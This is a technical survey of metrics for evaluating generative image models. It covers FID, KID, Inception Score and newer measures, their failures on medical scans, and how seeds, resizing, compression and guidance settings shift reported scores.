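CIFAR-10 looks like a better match for ImageNet, which also contains ships, dogs and frogs, but Inception-v3 still mislabels some of its photographs. Barratt and Sharma listed the ten classes that the network predicted most often for CIFAR-10. Some fit well, such as airliner, container ship and Japanese spaniel. "Sorrel" also fits, because in ImageNet it means a reddish-brown horse, not a garden herb as Barratt and Sharma describe it. Milk can and fox squirrel do not fit. Liu, Wei and colleagues (2018), in *An Improved Evaluation Framework for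 Generative Adversarial Networks*, ran the network on 5,000 CIFAR-10 photographs of birds and found that its most common prediction was fox squirrel, at 10.1%. The next four predictions were all kinds of bird, but those four together accounted for only 22.7% of the photographs.

This happens partly because ImageNet's classes are narrower than CIFAR-10's. CIFAR-10 has one class for all cats, while ImageNet has separate classes for several breeds, so the network divides the probability among them and an unrelated class can get the highest probability. Barratt and Sharma measured the resulting uncertainty as the average entropy of the class probabilities, in bits. One bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss, and each further bit doubles the number of equally likely options.

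| Images | Average entropy | Equivalent number of equally likely classes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNet validation photographs | 1.97 bits | 4 |
| CIFAR-10 training photographs | 4.66 bits | 25 |
| Random pixels | 6.51 bits | 91 |

By this measure, CIFAR-10 photographs are closer to random pixels than to ImageNet photographs. A generator can therefore score higher than the real images by producing pictures that are easier to classify. With entropies in bits, IS is 2 to the power H(y) − H(y|x). If the overall mix of predicted classes stays the same and each prediction becomes one bit more certain, IS doubles, even though the pictures are now less like CIFAR-10.

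IS also depends more on the choice of network when the images come from outside ImageNet. Barratt and Sharma scored the same photographs with three versions of the Inception network, whose accuracy on ImageNet's validation photographs ranged from 75.6% to 77.7%. The highest score for the CIFAR-10 photographs, 11.24, was 15% above the lowest, 9.74. The gap for ImageNet photographs was under 5%. A 15% difference could easily decide which of two generators appears better, so Barratt and Sharma advise using the original IS only for ImageNet generators and training a new classifier for any other dataset.

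FID and KID avoid the mismatched class labels, but their features still come from the same training. Liu and colleagues argue that Inception-v3 has learned little about the fine texture of faces and that many of its features are irrelevant to them. They tested FID on CelebA faces with three kinds of damage:

| Damage | FID |
| --- | --- |
| Random noise of up to 33 brightness levels on every pixel | 75.9 |
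| Seven of 64 squares covered with a colour taken from the face | 74.3 |
| Two random swaps among 16 squares | 70.9 |

People judged the noisy faces the least damaged and the faces with swapped squares the most damaged, the reverse of the FID order. When Liu and colleagues replaced Inception-v3 with the encoder of an autoencoder trained on faces, the distances put the images in the same order as people did.

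The low FID for swapped squares probably has to do with pooling, which can let an eye on the chin contribute nearly as much to the features as an eye in its proper place. However, the three FIDs are close together, and slightly weaker noise would have lowered the first one. The experiment provides a case where FID is misleading for faces, but it doesn't estimate how often this happens.

### Simulated scans with known statistics

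With real scans, nobody knows the true distribution of every medically important property. Kelkar, Gotsis and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing the ability of generative adversarial networks*, avoided this problem by training StyleGAN2 on simulated scans. The simulation software determines the scans' properties, so the researchers could measure how far the generated images departed from them. They trained a separate GAN on each dataset, with at least 100,000 images in each, and evaluated it on 10,000.

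The clearest failure involved simulated breast slices. Radiologists divide breasts into four types by their proportions of fat and glandular tissue, which affect the risk of cancer and how well mammography can detect it. The ratio of fat to glandular tissue formed four groups of the correct sizes in the simulated slices, but several of these groups were missing or distorted in the GAN's slices. The GAN's slices looked realistic apart from some broken ligaments. FID improved during training and then levelled off, while the error in the tissue ratio fluctuated without levelling off.

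Kelkar and colleagues also simulated the texture of mammograms. They blurred half of the images in one dataset, as if two clinics had supplied scans of different sharpness. The GAN trained on this dataset failed to reproduce some of the texture statistics of the blurred half, yet its FID was comparable to those of GANs trained on one kind of image.

A third simulation produced ultrasound speckle, the grainy pattern that forms when sound waves bounce off many tiny structures. The brightness of the grain gives an estimate of how many of these structures lie in each small region of tissue. For the densest speckle, the average estimate was 9.78 for the GAN's images and 7.54 for the simulated images.

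One of the speckle results favours FID. When 5% of the training images came from a second kind of speckle, the GAN failed to reproduce that kind. Its FID was among the highest of the speckle experiments, but its error on the specialised speckle measure was the lowest. Kelkar and colleagues suggest that the second kind may have been too rare to affect the specialised measure. A statistic chosen for its medical meaning can therefore also fail to reveal a missing class when researchers reduce it to one number.

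These experiments are strong evidence that a good FID does not guarantee medically correct images, but they don't establish that Inception-v3 caused the failure. Four groups of breasts can merge into one without much change in the mean and covariance, so the Fréchet distance might have been low with any features. Testing KID or another feature extractor would have helped to separate the two explanations, but Kelkar and colleagues did neither.

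*Report on the AAPM Grand Challenge on deep generative modeling* (Deshpande, Kelkar and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2023 competition, held by the American Association of Physicists in Medicine, that used images from the same simulation software. Twelve entrants trained generators on about 108,000 breast slices and submitted 10,000 images each. The organisers excluded three entries because their FID was above 30, and one of these had also copied training images. They ranked the other nine generators by how closely their images matched the training images on more than 3,400 measurements per image, including texture, the shapes of tissue regions and the structure of ligaments.

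This ranking agreed poorly with the FID ranking. The disagreement alone does not show that FID is wrong, because the organisers' ranking depended on choices such as giving every measurement equal weight. The winner came first for tissue shape and ligaments but eighth out of nine for texture. Deshpande and colleagues do not claim that the measurements cover everything relevant to a diagnosis.

The faults found by inspection are harder to dispute. All nine generators produced ligaments that broke off or faded into the background. Two flipped nearly half of their images, probably because their developers had rotated the training images to get more variety. Coverage is the share of real images with a generated image nearby, measured here on a two-dimensional summary of the measurements. Eight of the nine generators had a coverage of 0.0 for fatty breasts, which made up a tenth of the training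 data. For most generators, a classifier had assigned roughly the right share of images to the fatty type, so counting predicted classes would not have revealed this fault.

All nine had passed the FID check, though a limit of 30 is lenient. The check did remove visibly unrealistic entries, which is a reasonable use of FID.

### Features learned from scans

An obvious remedy is to replace Inception-v3 with a network trained on scans. The usual training data is RadImageNet, a collection of about 1.35 million computed tomography (CT), magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) and ultrasound images. *M3-Score* uses RadioDINO, which was trained on RadImageNet without labels, and compares it with Inception-v3 and CLIP on brain MRI.

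The main test measures how well each network's features separate real scans from those of a diffusion model. It has three steps:

1. Average the features of 500 real scans from 500 patients to find their centre.
2. Measure the distance from this centre for 500 generated scans and for 500 real scans from other patients.
3. Compute the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen generated scan is farther from the centre than a randomly chosen real one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation.

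| Features | Diffusion model | Weaker brain-scan generator |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inception-v3 | 0.555 | 0.967 |
| CLIP | 0.582 | 0.999 |
| RadioDINO | 0.819 | 0.986 |

RadioDINO has a clear advantage only with the better generator, whose scans are hard to tell from real ones by eye. With the weaker generator, all three networks separate real from generated scans almost perfectly. Distance from the centre is also a crude criterion, since generated scans can differ from real ones in direction without being farther away. The Inception features can therefore still contain useful information despite an AUC of 0.555. FID, which uses the same features, ranked the better generator (68.4) ahead of the weaker one (173.4) and placed synthetic chest CT scans farthest from the real brain scans (319.9). CMMD, which uses CLIP features, wrongly placed the chest scans closer to the real brain scans than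 the weaker generator's brain scans. The weaker generator was also trained on a different type of MRI from the reference scans, which may have contributed to CMMD's error.

In another experiment, *M3-Score* tested whether a distance reacts more to damage in a tumour than in healthy tissue. The researchers added noise to the tumour in 200 brain images, using outlines drawn by experts. For comparison, they added the same noise to a region of the same shape on the opposite side of the brain. They then divided the change in the distance for damaged tumours by the change for damaged healthy regions. A ratio of 1 means the distance reacts equally to both.

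With RadioDINO features, the ratio ranged from 1.39 to 1.71 at the three strongest noise levels, while KID's ranged from 1.06 to 1.08. Inception features with RadioDINO's kernel gave ratios of 1.08 to 1.10, so the difference came from the features, not the kernel. A second comparison, using healthy regions with a texture similar to the tumour's, gave much the same result.

With weaker noise, however, the RadioDINO distance was zero, so it did not detect the damage. At the weakest of the three noise levels it did detect, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio was 0.94 to 2.14, which includes 1. When the researchers erased the region completely, none of the distances changed much more for tumours than for healthy tissue.

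RadioDINO features can also be too insensitive to defects. Real scans with a 64 × 64 pixel black square in the middle had a distance of 0.044, lower than the 0.073 for the diffusion model's intact scans. *M3-Score* interprets this as robustness to artefacts, but a scan with part of the brain blacked out is useless for most purposes. FID was much worse for the scans with the black square (212.7) than for the diffusion model's scans (68.4).

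### Evidence for ImageNet features

Woodland, Castelo and colleagues (2023) found in *Feature Extraction for Generative Medical Imaging Evaluation* that ImageNet features matched experts' judgments better than RadImageNet features did. They trained 16 StyleGAN2 generators, four each on chest X-rays, liver CT, brain MRI and heart MRI. In each group of four, one was trained without data augmentation (artificial changes that add variety to the training images) and the other three each used a different augmentation method.

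They then computed Fréchet distances with 11 feature extractors. Four network designs, including Inception-v3, each came in two versions, one trained on ImageNet and one on RadImageNet. The other three networks were trained only on ImageNet. Five specialists with medical degrees rated how realistic 20 images looked for each generator, half of them real, on a scale from 1 to 3. Three radiologists also ranked the chest X-ray generators after viewing 35 images from each.

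The ImageNet-based distances ranked the chest X-ray generators in the same order as the radiologists. With Inception-v3 trained on RadImageNet, the generator without augmentation scored best, although a thoracic radiologist had noticed obviously distorted anatomy in several of its images. For liver CT, the specialists found the images from a method called DiffAugment the most realistic, but the RadImageNet distances ranked it among the worst. RadImageNet contains about 300,000 CT scans, so a lack of CT scans in the training data does not explain the error.

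The expert evidence is less consistent than these examples suggest. The table below gives rank correlations calculated from the published distances and the specialists' ratings. A positive value means generators with lower distances tended to produce images that the specialists found closer to real scans.

| Scans | Inception-v3 trained on ImageNet | Inception-v3 trained on RadImageNet |
| --- | --- | --- |
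| Chest X-rays | 0.40 | 0.63 |
| Liver CT | 0.80 | −0.40 |
| Brain MRI | −0.40 | −0.32 |
| Heart MRI | 1.00 | 0.80 |

For this network, most of the ImageNet version's advantage comes from liver CT. On chest X-rays, the RadImageNet version agrees slightly better with the specialists, who ranked the generators in a different order from the radiologists. Each correlation uses only four generators, and the specialists saw only ten generated images from each, so small differences in the table mean little.

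Woodland and colleagues highlight a significant correlation between SwAV, a network trained on ImageNet without labels, and the specialists' ratings across all 16 generators. The correlation was 0.475, with a p-value of 0.064, which is above the 0.05 threshold they had set for correlations. Their results are good evidence that training on scans does not automatically improve a score, but weaker evidence that ImageNet features are reliable for scans.

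### Whether the two findings conflict

*M3-Score* and a study by Woodland and colleagues used networks trained on the same collection of scans but reached nearly opposite conclusions. The two studies differ in how the networks were trained, what the distances were used for, and how success was judged.

Woodland and colleagues suspect that training their RadImageNet networks to assign medical labels made them concentrate on small abnormal regions, which is useful for detecting disease but not for judging the quality of a whole image. RadioDINO was trained without labels, so its training did not encourage this focus. But it also has a different architecture, and neither study isolates the effect of the training method.

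The tasks also differ. Woodland and colleagues ranked versions of one GAN that were sometimes very similar, while *M3-Score* separated individual real scans from generated ones. A network could do well at one task and badly at the other.

The most important difference between the studies is probably what they checked the distances against. Woodland and colleagues used experts' judgments, while *M3-Score* used the known origin of each scan. An image can look real to an expert and still differ measurably from real scans, as may have happened with Woodland and colleagues' brain scans. Training had become unstable on this dataset, and the distance with RadImageNet Inception features rose from 0.05 without augmentation to 1.55 with DiffAugment. FID rose only from 7.09 to 8.80, and the specialists rated the generated scans slightly more realistic than the real ones.

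The RadImageNet distance did not match the specialists' ratings, but it may have reflected a real fault that could not be seen in ten images, such as a loss of variety. SwAV's distance also rose nearly sixfold, so a quirk of RadImageNet is a less likely explanation.

The results are therefore compatible. Neither study compared RadioDINO with expert ratings, so although it separates real from generated scans, it may not rank generators as radiologists do. *M3-Score* concludes that researchers have to test a feature extractor for the intended task and cannot infer its suitability from its training images.

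### Fréchet Radiomic Distance

Konz, Osuala and colleagues (2024), in *Fréchet Radiomic Distance (FRD)*, replace learned features with 464 radiomic features. These are measurements with fixed definitions, including measures of brightness and texture, that medical researchers already use to describe scans.

For example, the four-pixel rows dark, dark, bright, bright and dark, bright, dark, bright have the same average brightness. But only one of the three neighbouring pairs in the first row combines dark with bright, while all three in the second do. The first row also has two runs of two equal pixels, and the second has four runs of one. Radiomic features count such pairs and runs across the whole image, and count connected patches of equal brightness by size.

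FRD is computed in four steps:

1. Filter each image in several ways to separate coarse structure from fine detail.
2. Take the brightness and texture measurements of the original and filtered images.
3. Rescale each measurement by its mean and standard deviation in the reference set, so that measurements with large units do not dominate.
4. Compute the Fréchet distance between the two sets of measurements and take its logarithm.

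The features have definite meanings, so a researcher can find out what has changed. Konz and colleagues examined a model that turns MRI scans of the lower spine into CT-like images, and found that 37 measurements, mostly of texture, accounted for half of the total change. Inception features can't be interpreted in this way. When the researchers tried to visualise a change in them as an image, they got abstract patterns.

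In another spine experiment, which compared six models for turning MRI into CT, MUNIT had the best FID and KID scores, although its images had visibly lost bone structure and it did worst of the six in a segmentation test. It scored poorly on FRD and on RadFID, the Fréchet distance computed with features from an Inception network trained on RadImageNet.

To compare the features themselves, Konz and colleagues tested whether distance from the centre of a reference set could identify scans from a different source. The AUCs were:

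| Scans to tell apart | ImageNet features | RadImageNet features | Radiomic features |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Breast MRI from two scanner manufacturers | 0.43 | 0.35 | 1.00 |
| Two types of brain MRI | 0.91 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Lower spine, MRI and CT | 0.89 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Abdomen, MRI and CT | 0.94 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

Even radiologists find it hard to see differences between breast scans from different manufacturers' machines, but these differences can make diagnostic software less accurate. Radiomic features separated the scans by manufacturer perfectly, while both sets of learned features did worse than chance. But ImageNet features were better at separating the two types of brain MRI, so the radiomic features used by FRD are not always more sensitive.

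Konz and colleagues also compared the distances with human judgement. Two breast radiologists and a surgical oncologist rated 90 generated mammograms on a six-point scale from obviously fake to obviously real. The images were divided by data source and scan angle into six groups of 15. Groups with a lower FRD tended to get higher ratings, with a correlation of about −0.65. FID and RadFID tended to be worse for the groups that the readers rated more realistic. RadFID did worse than FID, which fits Woodland and colleagues' finding about RadImageNet features. With only six groups, though, a correlation has to reach about 0.81 in size to be statistically significant, so this is weak evidence for FRD.

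FID and KID can still detect large differences between medical generators. Konz and colleagues trained StyleGAN2-ADA on four kinds of scan and compared an early, visibly worse version with the fully trained one. FID, KID, RadFID and FRD gave the fully trained version the better score for all four, while CMMD gave the early version the better score for breast MRI.

FRD gives fairly steady results even with very small sets of scans, but part of that steadiness may come from the logarithm, which compresses differences. FRD keeps the Fréchet formula, so it compares only means and covariances. Unlike FID, it is not symmetric, because the rescaling depends on which set serves as the reference. Because the measurements cover the entire image, a small missing lesion may barely affect them. *M3-Score* makes the related objection that measurements of brightness and texture miss larger anatomical structures,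 but it does not compare its own distance with FRD.

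## Audits of trained generators and published rankings

In the medical studies, replacing the feature extractor could reverse a ranking of generators, and less obvious choices can do the same. A published FID comes from one trained copy of a generator, one group of sampling settings, one reference set and one piece of software. Changing any of these can move the score by more than the improvement a paper reports.

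### Training the same generator twice

A network starts training from random weights and receives the training images in random order. Training a diffusion model also adds fresh random noise to the images at every step. A number called the seed determines these random choices, so training again with a new seed gives a different network. Most papers report results for a single trained network, and any error bar usually shows only how FID varies across several sets of images generated by that network.

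Dufour and colleagues measured how much FID varies between sets of images from the same network and between networks trained with different seeds. They trained 25 copies of one SiT model, a type closely related to ordinary diffusion models, on ImageNet and generated ten sets of 50,000 images from each copy. The average FID was 34.74, which is high because the models used no guidance. The standard deviation was 0.137 between sets from the same network and 0.438, or 3.2 times as large, between the averages of different networks. The best of the 250 scores was 33.59 and the worst was 35.69.

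They then varied one source of chance at a time. The noise added during training produced 77% of the full standard deviation, the starting weights 67% and the order of the images 51%. These shares add up to more than 100% partly because standard deviations do not add and partly because the sources interact. When they fixed all three sources and repeated the training 24 times, rounding differences between graphics processors still led to different weights, but the standard deviation of FID was only 0.047.

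Larger networks and longer training did not remove the variation. Across four model sizes and up to two million training steps, the standard deviation between networks stayed between 0.74% and 2.06% of the average FID, with a median of 1.30%. For the largest model, the luckiest network needed one million steps to reach the FID that the unluckiest reached after two million. A developer who trained one network with each of two methods could therefore report that one method halved training time when the difference was entirely due to luck.

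The paper gives three different limits below which readers should treat a gap as inconclusive: about 1.3% in the abstract, 2% in its practical advice, and 3% to 4% in another passage. The 3% to 4% limit is the right one for comparing two methods with one run each. Both runs vary, so the standard deviation of their difference is √2 × 1.3%, or about 1.8%, and chance differences exceed 3.6% only one time in 20. Two runs of the same method differ by more than 1.3% almost half the time, so a gap slightly above 1.3% is hardly more conclusive than one below it.

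Vashist and colleagues measured an FID of 1.65 for JiT-H/16, a larger relative of JiT-B, and 1.69 for IMM (Inductive Moment Matching), which can generate an image in a few steps and here used eight. Each score had a standard deviation of about 0.01 over three sets of images, so variation between sets probably doesn't explain the 2.4% gap, but variation between training runs could. If that variation has a standard deviation of 1.3%, two equally good methods would differ by at least 2.4% about one time in five.

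Guidance may reduce this uncertainty. When Dufour and colleagues tuned the guidance strength separately for every network and set of images, the standard deviation between networks fell to 0.67%, which would make a gap of 2.4% unlikely to be chance. But that figure comes from one model size, and in shorter training runs at the best learning rates, the standard deviation was 1.7% to 2.3% even with tuned guidance. None of these experiments included a generator with an FID below 2, so it is safest to call JiT and IMM tied on FID. With DINOv2 features, the Fréchet distance is 80 for JiT and 129 for IMM, a gap far too large to be explained by chance differences between training runs.

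Random variation between training runs matters less to someone choosing between two trained networks. They are comparing networks rather than methods, so the relevant errors are the small variation between sets of generated images and any difference in small-sample bias.

There is little evidence on how far these percentages apply outside SiT and ImageNet. *Inflationary Flows* (2024) reports FIDs of 16.41 and 15.63 for two initialization seeds of a diffusion-based model trained on animal faces, a gap of about 5%. Two runs are too few to estimate a standard deviation, but a gap this large would be unusual if the standard deviation were 1.3%.

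The uncertainty in a method's average FID shrinks only with the square root of the number of training runs. At an FID of 15, a single run has a 95% margin of about ±0.38. Distinguishing two methods whose true averages differ by 0.1 would take about 30 runs of each.

### Resizing, compression and network versions

Inception-v3 takes images of 299 × 299 pixels, so the evaluation software has to resize images of any other size. When it shrinks a face from 1,024 pixels across to 299, each new pixel replaces more than three old ones in each direction and should average all of them. Some programs use only the few nearest pixels, however large the reduction. This causes aliasing, which turns fine details such as hair into jagged, noisy patterns.

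In *On Aliased Resizing and Surprising Subtleties in GAN Evaluation* (2021), Parmar, Zhang and Zhu found that two common FID programs, written for PyTorch and TensorFlow, had this fault, while the image library PIL averaged correctly. They resized the FFHQ photographs with PIL's bicubic method to make a reference set. They then resized the same photographs, and faces from StyleGAN2, in five ways:

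| Resizing method | FID of the same photographs | FID of StyleGAN2 faces |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PIL, bicubic | 0 | 2.98 |
| PIL, bilinear | 0.64 | 4.03 |
| TensorFlow, bilinear | 4.34 | 7.45 |
| PyTorch, bilinear | 4.36 | 7.45 |
| Nearest pixel, no averaging | 7.43 | 10.67 |

Real photographs resized in PyTorch had a worse FID than generated faces resized in PIL. The KID of the StyleGAN2 faces rose from about 0.0005 to 0.005 when they were resized in PyTorch instead of PIL. A researcher can easily introduce such a mismatch by downloading stored statistics for the real images and processing the generated ones with different software.

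Resizing the real and generated images with the same method removes most of the error, but not all. With PyTorch's method on both sets, the FID was 2.75 instead of 2.98 for faces, and 57.46 instead of 65.32 for portraits from artworks. Aliasing destroys detail in both sets, which probably hides some of the differences between them.

The method used to resize training images also affects FID. Parmar and colleagues shrank FFHQ to 256 pixels in several ways and trained StyleGAN2 three times on each version. The average FID was 6.21 with PIL's bicubic method and 4.82 with the nearest-pixel method, even though the nearest-pixel method visibly damaged the training images. The standard deviations were 0.23 and 0.09, so random variation between training runs is unlikely to explain the difference. They suspect that properly resized photographs retain more detail and are therefore harder to imitate.

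File formats have a similar effect. JPEG compression discards detail that people hardly notice. Parmar and colleagues saved FFHQ photographs at JPEG quality 75, PIL's default, and found an FID of about 21 between the compressed photographs and the uncompressed originals, compared with about 3 for StyleGAN2's faces.

Compressing generated images can also improve their FID. The photographs in LSUN Churches were JPEGs of quality 75, and a StyleGAN2 model trained on them only partly reproduced the compression artifacts. Saving its output as JPEGs of quality 87 added more of these artifacts and lowered FID by 13%, from 4.00 to 3.48, with no change to the generator.

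Parmar and colleagues also found that the resizing method could change which stage of training, or which of several training methods, had the best FID. They released clean-fid, a program that resizes images correctly and includes stored statistics for common datasets, and recommended saving new training images in the lossless PNG format.

The Inception Score also varies with the copy of the Inception network used. Barratt and Sharma compared three networks on CIFAR-10 photographs. The older Inception-v2 gave the highest score, but the scores from two copies of Inception-v3 also differed by 11%, at 9.74 in PyTorch and 10.85 in Keras. Barratt and Sharma attribute this difference to the networks' weights. Differences in resizing may also have contributed, since CIFAR-10 images have to be enlarged about ninefold.

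### How widely the reference images are spread

Even with identical software, the same improvement in the images can raise or lower FID depending on the reference set, as happened when Stable Diffusion was run with extra denoising steps. In *Rethinking FID Through the Geometry of the Reference Dataset*, Lee and Pak tested whether they could predict the direction of the change from two properties of the real images.

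The first, density, is the average negative logarithm of the distance in feature space from each real image to its 80th nearest neighbour. The second, effective rank, estimates the number of directions along which the features vary. It is e to the power of the entropy of the singular values (the amounts of variation along the principal axes) after they are scaled to add up to one. Two equal values give an effective rank of 2, while shares of 0.9 and 0.1 give about 1.4.

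Lee and Pak generated one image for each real image in six reference sets, and did this at each of eight step settings. They kept the guidance strength at 7.5 and reused the same random seed for each prompt, so that only the number of steps changed.

The table converts the published densities back into typical distances. The last two columns give R², the share of the variation in FID across the eight settings that precision or recall accounts for in a straight-line fit:

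| Reference set | Typical distance | Effective rank | FID with more steps | R² with precision | R² with recall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CelebA-HQ (faces) | 10.6 | 1,220 | Improves | 0.95 | 0.00 |
| FFHQ (faces) | 11.9 | 1,243 | Improves | 0.99 | 0.67 |
| COCO | 14.4 | 1,337 | Worsens | 0.68 | 0.83 |
| ImageNet | 14.6 | 1,431 | Worsens | 0.69 | 0.95 |
| MJHQ-30K | 15.5 | 1,341 | In between | 0.73 | 0.03 |
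| Flickr30K | 16.4 | 1,341 | Worsens | 0.31 | 0.85 |

Density accounted for 71% of the differences between datasets in how FID changed with the number of steps, and effective rank accounted for 66%. When Lee and Pak measured quality by ImageReward scores instead of the number of steps, density accounted for 55% and effective rank for 53%. The problem remained with KID, which uses a different formula, and with the DINOv2 distance, which uses different features. Density accounted for 76% of the differences with KID and 83% with the DINOv2 distance.

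The last two columns suggest a reason. With faces as the reference, FID mostly followed precision, which reflects fidelity. With ImageNet, COCO or Flickr30K, it followed recall more closely, so a setting that improved the images but made them less varied could raise FID.

The results clearly depend on the reference set, but the reason is less clear. The study used only two sets of faces and four mixed collections, so almost any property that separates faces from mixed scenes would predict the trends well. FID also behaved better with MJHQ-30K than with COCO and ImageNet, even though MJHQ-30K is less dense. Lee and Pak recommend using concentrated sets such as FFHQ, though FFHQ is of little help to developers whose generators must produce more than faces. Alternatively, they recommend reporting density and effective rank with the score.

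### Guidance

Guidance trades diversity for fidelity on purpose. At each denoising step, the diffusion model makes one prediction with the requested class or caption, c, and another without it, u. It then combines them:

guided prediction = u + g(c − u)

where g is the guidance strength. Suppose that for one pixel u is 0.2 and c is 0.5. A strength of 1 gives 0.5, the ordinary prediction for the class, while a strength of 2 gives 0.8, moving further in the same direction.

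In theory, guidance of strength g multiplies the probability of each image by pᵍ⁻¹, where p is the probability that the image belongs to the requested class. Suppose two pictures of a dog are equally likely without guidance, but one is twice as likely to be recognised as the requested breed. At a strength of 4, the generator produces that picture 2³ = 8 times as often as the other. Guidance therefore makes clear, typical pictures more common and unusual ones rarer.

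In Chen's tests of DiT-XL/2, FID was lowest at a strength of 2 for all six ImageNet classes, while KID was lowest at 1 for two of them. The class numbered 910 is the clearest example of what FID leaves out:

| Guidance strength | FID | KID | Precision | Recall | ZID's signed readout |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 121.0 | 0.047 | 0.41 | 0.73 | +44.7 |
| 2 | 76.4 | 0.009 | 0.69 | 0.54 | −5.9 |
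| 4 | 92.0 | 0.032 | 0.81 | 0.34 | −71.5 |
| 8 | 121.3 | 0.057 | 0.77 | 0.11 | −128.3 |

All the FIDs are inflated because each set has only 500 images, but the sample size is the same throughout. The FIDs at strengths of 1 and 8 are practically equal, although the set at strength 1 contains many unrealistic images and the set at strength 8 has lost most of its variety.

SiT-XL/2 behaved similarly at strengths from 1 to 16. For class 910, FID was better at 16 than at 1 (107.2 versus 125.8), so a developer who compared only those two settings by FID would have chosen 16, despite its severe loss of diversity.

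The signed values in the last column come from ZID, which also separated Chen's visual noise from photographs. ZID compares how similar the real images are to one another with how similar the generated images are to one another. Suppose three real images have feature values of −2, 0 and 2, and three generated ones have −1, 0 and 1. With the Gaussian kernel exp(−distance²/8), the similarities of the three real pairs add up to 1.35 and those of the generated pairs to 2.37. The difference, real minus generated, is −1.02, which is negative because the generated images are too close together.

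KID adds the similarities within the real and generated sets, so a rise in one can cancel a fall in the other. ZID also subtracts them, which preserves the direction of the change. Chen tests whether the difference is larger than chance would produce by randomly reassigning the images to the two sets and recomputing it. ZID does this with a broad kernel, a narrow kernel and a graph that links each image to its nearest neighbours. It reports a direction only if the combined result is significant and the individually strong differences have the same sign. A positive readout means the generated images are too spread out, and a larger number means stronger evidence.

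For DiT-XL/2, the readout was positive at a strength of 1 and negative at 2, 4 and 8 in all six classes. The images generated at the setting with the best FID had therefore already lost some variety. For SiT-XL/2, the readout was positive at 1 and negative from 4 upwards in every class.

ZID does not always give a direction. For a CIFAR-10 diffusion model with 15 or 25 denoising steps, the three comparisons conflicted and Chen assigned no direction. The readout also describes only the spread of the features, so a negative value does not mean the individual images look realistic.

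Guidance can also change how trained networks rank, so the network with the best unguided FID may be the wrong one to use with guidance. When Dufour and colleagues tuned the guidance for their 25 SiT networks, the average FID fell from 34.7 to 7.4, and eight networks moved by at least five places in the ranking. The rank correlation between the unguided and guided orders was 0.73.

### BigGAN above IMM

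Vashist and colleagues found a case in which FID ranks a generator with little variety above a more varied one. They measured an FID of 6.67 for BigGAN and 8.11 for IMM with a single step. They showed random samples from several ImageNet classes, in which IMM's images look more varied.

Chance does not explain the ranking. Each FID came from three sets of 100,000 images, and the standard deviations were only 0.05 and 0.08. The gap of about 20% is also much larger than the training variation measured for SiT.

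Vashist and colleagues used two versions of the Chamfer distance to separate fidelity from diversity. Chamfer-Fidelity is the average distance from each generated image to the nearest real one, and Chamfer-Coverage is the average distance from each real image to the nearest generated one. Lower is better for both. If the real images lie at 0 and 10 and the generated ones at 0 and 1, Chamfer-Fidelity is 0.5, because both generated images are close to a real one. Chamfer-Coverage is 4.5, because no generated image is close to the real image at 10.

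With DINOv2 features, the results were:

| Generator | FID | DINOv2 distance | Chamfer-Fidelity | Chamfer-Coverage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BigGAN | 6.67 | 743 | 81.8 | 70.7 |
| IMM, 1 step | 8.11 | 384 | 80.5 | 60.0 |
| IMM, 8 steps | 1.69 | 129 | 63.6 | 54.9 |
| DiT-XL/2, 250 steps | 1.92 | 109 | 58.0 | 53.9 |
| StyleGAN-XL | 2.09 | 318 | 76.2 | 62.6 |

BigGAN and one-step IMM fall short of real images in fidelity by about the same amount, but IMM covers the real images much better. Recall is also higher for IMM, at 0.38 compared with 0.06 for BigGAN. Precision is slightly higher for BigGAN, at 0.12 compared with 0.09, so its better FID may partly reflect a real advantage in fidelity. But a single FID doesn't show how much variety BigGAN lacks, and the DINOv2 distance ranks IMM ahead.

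The evidence is limited because Vashist and colleagues proposed the Chamfer measures themselves and judged variety by eye, without a formal human study. But the pattern fits Stein and colleagues' finding that FID often favours GANs over diffusion models that people find more realistic. StyleGAN-XL and DiT-XL/2 also have nearly equal FIDs but very different DINOv2 and Chamfer distances.

IMM's FID also depends heavily on the number of sampling steps. The same trained network scored 8.11 with one step, 3.67 with two, 2.19 with four and 1.69 with eight. A table that lists only "IMM" and one FID therefore omits a setting that can change the score by more than six points.

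### What to fix and state

Two FIDs, KIDs or Inception Scores are comparable only if the researchers used the same evaluation procedure and reported enough detail for others to check it. They should fix and state:

- **The real images.** For FID and KID, this means the exact reference set, including how the researchers cropped it, shrank it and saved it.
- **The evaluation software.** A reader needs the program and its version, the copy of the feature extractor, the resizing method and the file format of the generated images.
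- **The number of images.** It has to be the same for both generators because of small-sample bias. The images should also be random samples, since selecting them to match the real images' predicted classes lowers FID.
- **The sampling settings.** These include the guidance strength, the number of steps and how the developers chose them. The settings may differ between generators, but each developer should have had a similar opportunity to tune them.
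- **The number of training runs.** An error bar should state whether it comes from new training runs or only from new images. An average is better than the best result, which improves with the number of attempts.

The easiest way to meet most of these conditions is to generate new images from the published networks and score them all with one program, as Vashist and colleagues did for 32 combinations of generator and sampling setting. Copying scores from older papers is riskier. Vashist and colleagues measured an FID of 6.67 for BigGAN, while Chong and Forsyth measured 9.94, and a reader cannot tell from these scores how much of the difference comes from the model version, the sampling settings, the number of images or the software. Even with rescoring, measuring how much scores vary by chance between training runs requires additional runs.

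## Testing generated images on the task they are for

The qualities that generated images need depend on what they will be used for. *Classification Accuracy Score for Conditional Generative Models* (Ravuri and Vinyals, 2019) illustrates this with an example from speech. A speech recogniser and a speech synthesiser can use the same statistical model of sound. The recogniser has to work for every voice, even in a poor recording, so its model must cover the full variety of speech. The synthesiser only has to sound natural, which it can do in a single voice, so a loss of variety in the model might not harm it at all.

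FID and KID measure likeness in one feature space, whatever the images are for. They also ignore the labels that many practical datasets need. Suppose a generator draws perfect dogs when asked for cats and perfect cats when asked for dogs. If half the requests are for each animal, the whole set looks like the real one, and both distances are as low as they can be. But a classifier trained on these images and their labels would misclassify nearly every real animal.

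### Training on generated images, testing on real ones

*How good is my GAN?* (Shmelkov, Schmid and Alahari, 2018) defined two tests for generators that generate images of a requested class. GAN-train trains a classifier on generated images and measures its accuracy on real ones. GAN-test trains a classifier on real images and measures its accuracy on generated ones.

GAN-train falls if the images are unrealistic, lack variety or show the wrong class. GAN-test hardly depends on variety, because a generator that repeats one recognisable picture per class gets a perfect score. A high GAN-test score with a low GAN-train score therefore points to a loss of variety.

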